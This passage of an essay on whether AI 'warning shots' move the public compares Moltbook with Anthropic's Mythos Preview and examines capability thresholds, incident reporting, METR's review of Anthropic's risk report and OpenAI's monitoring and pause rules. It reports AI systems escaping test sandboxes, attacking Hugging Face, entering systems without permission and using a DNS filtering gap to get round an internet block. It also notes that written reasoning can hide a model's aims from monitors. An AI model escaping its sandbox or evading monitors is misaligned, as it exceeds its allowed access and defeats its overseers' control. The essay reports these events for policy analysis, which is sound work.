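People outside Anthropic heard that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous before they had a chance to play with it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, ten weeks after Moltbook opened, and said it was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million worth of free use.

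OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, and many experts laughed. This time outsiders had better ways to check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI then tried to measure the size of the step. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

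Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on how well models find new flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", though its practical advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

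Some coverage was calmer, such as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But one person quoted in the article said that Mythos could find more flaws with vaguer instructions than earlier models needed, which would make hacking possible for less skilled people.

Here is how the two events compare on the eight conditions:

| Condition | Moltbook | Claude Mythos Preview |
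|---|---|---|
| Likely | Happened | Happened |
| Timely | Yes, few agents yet ran anything vital | Yes, defenders had a head start |
| Visceral | Yes, but mostly because of the wrong posts | Weakly, since the danger was technical and had no victims |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | To the public, but less so to security researchers | Partly |
| Attribution | Confused | Clear, because the developer announced it |
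| Backlash | Little | Little |
| Response ready | For the database, but hardly for the agents | Yes, restricted access and help for defenders |

Mythos was only partly a surprise, because the industry had expected something like it. Four months earlier, *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (Babu, 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning special access for people who defend computer systems. Models of this kind did not stay restricted for long, as Anthropic put one of the same class on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

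Moltbook's playful start did not make it less sudden than Mythos. The two differ most clearly in attribution and response. Anthropic said what danger Mythos posed, chose who should hear about it first and gave them something to do, while Moltbook's audience had to work out which of many strange things mattered. But Mythos also had a rich company behind it and a more serious capability, so the comparison can't show how much Moltbook's playful start contributed to these differences.

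### Waiting, adapting or preparing

Neither event would satisfy people who want a halt, since AI development continued after both. The essayist Gwern, who thinks most people failed to heed Sydney, gives a general reason to expect this. In a passage that a reader quoted below Elmore (2025), *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Gwern writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an event did terrible damage, people would call it a disaster. If it didn't, anyone who wants to continue can cite it as proof that things turned out fine. The near-miss experiments partly support this, because people's choices depended on whether they saw a disaster that almost happened or one that didn't.

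Gwern's argument has limits, because people sometimes act on events that did little damage instead of explaining them away. New York limited shoe-shop X-rays before any well-documented serious injury, and biologists stopped work because of an injury they had only imagined.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, also thinks it is a mistake to count on warning shots, because a shock moves only people who already know what it would mean. Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. The news would arrive one hospital at a time, with one hospital blaming a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on a different explanation or lost interest. Campaigners therefore have to explain the danger beforehand, which they would be doing anyway.

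Elmore gives ChatGPT as an example of a warning shot that succeeded. Elmore already knew the linguists' arguments about whether a machine could master language, concluded on seeing ChatGPT that AI would surpass people within a lifetime, and left a job in another field. This counts somewhat against the claim that playful uses dull people to danger, because other people were using the same program to write playful verse at the time. But it is one person's story, and few of ChatGPT's first million users are likely to have reacted that way, which fits Elmore's point about preparation.

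Regulators' quick responses to Grok and cloned voices also support that point, because each regulator already had a law it could use. Neither needed the public to have a detailed theory of AI risk. Preparing a few hundred officials may be more efficient than preparing everyone.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful about the public's slow learning. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Similar delays with AI would give people time to learn its risks. An AI system will have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with an important one, and a system that takes orders too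 literally will fail in those early jobs. On this view, frivolous use tests a technology while its failures do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Sydney as an obvious fault that the developers had missed, and note that it fortunately appeared where little was at stake.

This account is less convincing when the danger doesn't depend on wide adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this would include paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. They call efforts such as Project Glasswing "important but insufficient" because models that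 anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They also admit that the American government is bad at this sort of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes the broader objection that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, this does not make AI a normal technology.

A problem that seems more serious is that gradual public use can't prepare society for a model that causes harm before anyone outside the company has tried it. This problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. The attack began during testing, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks come mainly from using AI in the world and much less from developing it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on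 Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the models included a research prototype that OpenAI had not planned to release. The public had never used this prototype, playfully or otherwise.

### Tests, reports and reviewers

Some safeguards depend much less on what the public finds funny or frightening. Companies can test a model's capabilities and decide in advance which results would require action. They can also report incidents and let outsiders check their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor include early warning systems and compulsory incident reports among the policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

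If a company fixes a threshold in advance, people can check a test result instead of arguing about whether something is alarming. OpenAI's rules set levels of cyber capability, including "High" and "Critical". In August 2026, as its models reached the critical level and after the attack on Hugging Face, the company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of one type of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also declared its rulebook out of date and began rewriting it. That may have been sensible, because nobody writing the old rules could have foreseen everything. But a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it on reaching it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company is learning from experience or loosening the rules.

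Tests also become less useful as models improve. On several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests could not show which was better. Researchers later built harder tests that made the gap clear. For finding flaws in source code, Epoch AI knew of no test that was still hard enough to measure the best models. A company could set a threshold for that ability but would have no good way to tell when a model crossed it.

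Incident reports are valuable partly because they lead to more reports. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and got into systems without permission. According to the Chinese news site Qianlong (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs, and the two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If each incident took place in a single run, a random check of 10,000 runs would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them.

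The public could not have noticed what the victims had missed, and nobody would have known if Anthropic had decided not to look, or had looked and kept quiet. Public records are a poor substitute for this kind of disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. A duty to report incidents would also cover the ones journalists pass over.

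Outside review can correct a company's own account. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

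METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could not have learned that, which is a strong argument for letting reviewers see confidential material. It also means the review was limited by the access Anthropic gave.

A judgement that models are safe because they are weak also needs regular checking, since models improve, and the improvement may happen inside a company before the public sees it.

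### Eleven days in September

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search task for which it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. According to Qianlong, it tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that finds the numerical address behind a website's name, to contact a public chatbot.

The incident makes a rather charming anecdote. An AI system that was stuck on a task asked another AI system for help. No harm to anyone came to light, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. If it had happened in a consumer app, people would probably have shared it as a joke.

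OpenAI instead compared it with the safety case, its written argument for why the training was safe enough. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", an assumption that was now false. Automated monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It told the public on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days.

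The incident met few of the LessWrong conditions. It was not visceral, and it caused no backlash before OpenAI acted, because nobody outside the company knew about it. OpenAI acted anyway because its staff had written down beforehand what was not supposed to happen and had set up a system to check for it.

Public opinion may still have played a part. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. The first had followed the very public attack on Hugging Face, and without that embarrassment OpenAI might have fixed the gap quietly and carried on. OpenAI also set its own conditions for resuming. It required itself to confirm the repair and do more testing, but not to get an outsider's agreement.

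One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the problem of explaining warnings away. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff therefore need a good explanation to continue, whereas after Sydney, people who wanted to stop had to persuade everyone else. The rule works only if the system raises an alarm. Fortune pointed to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims, so a model could pursue a harmful aim without writing anything for the monitors to catch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make that less likely.
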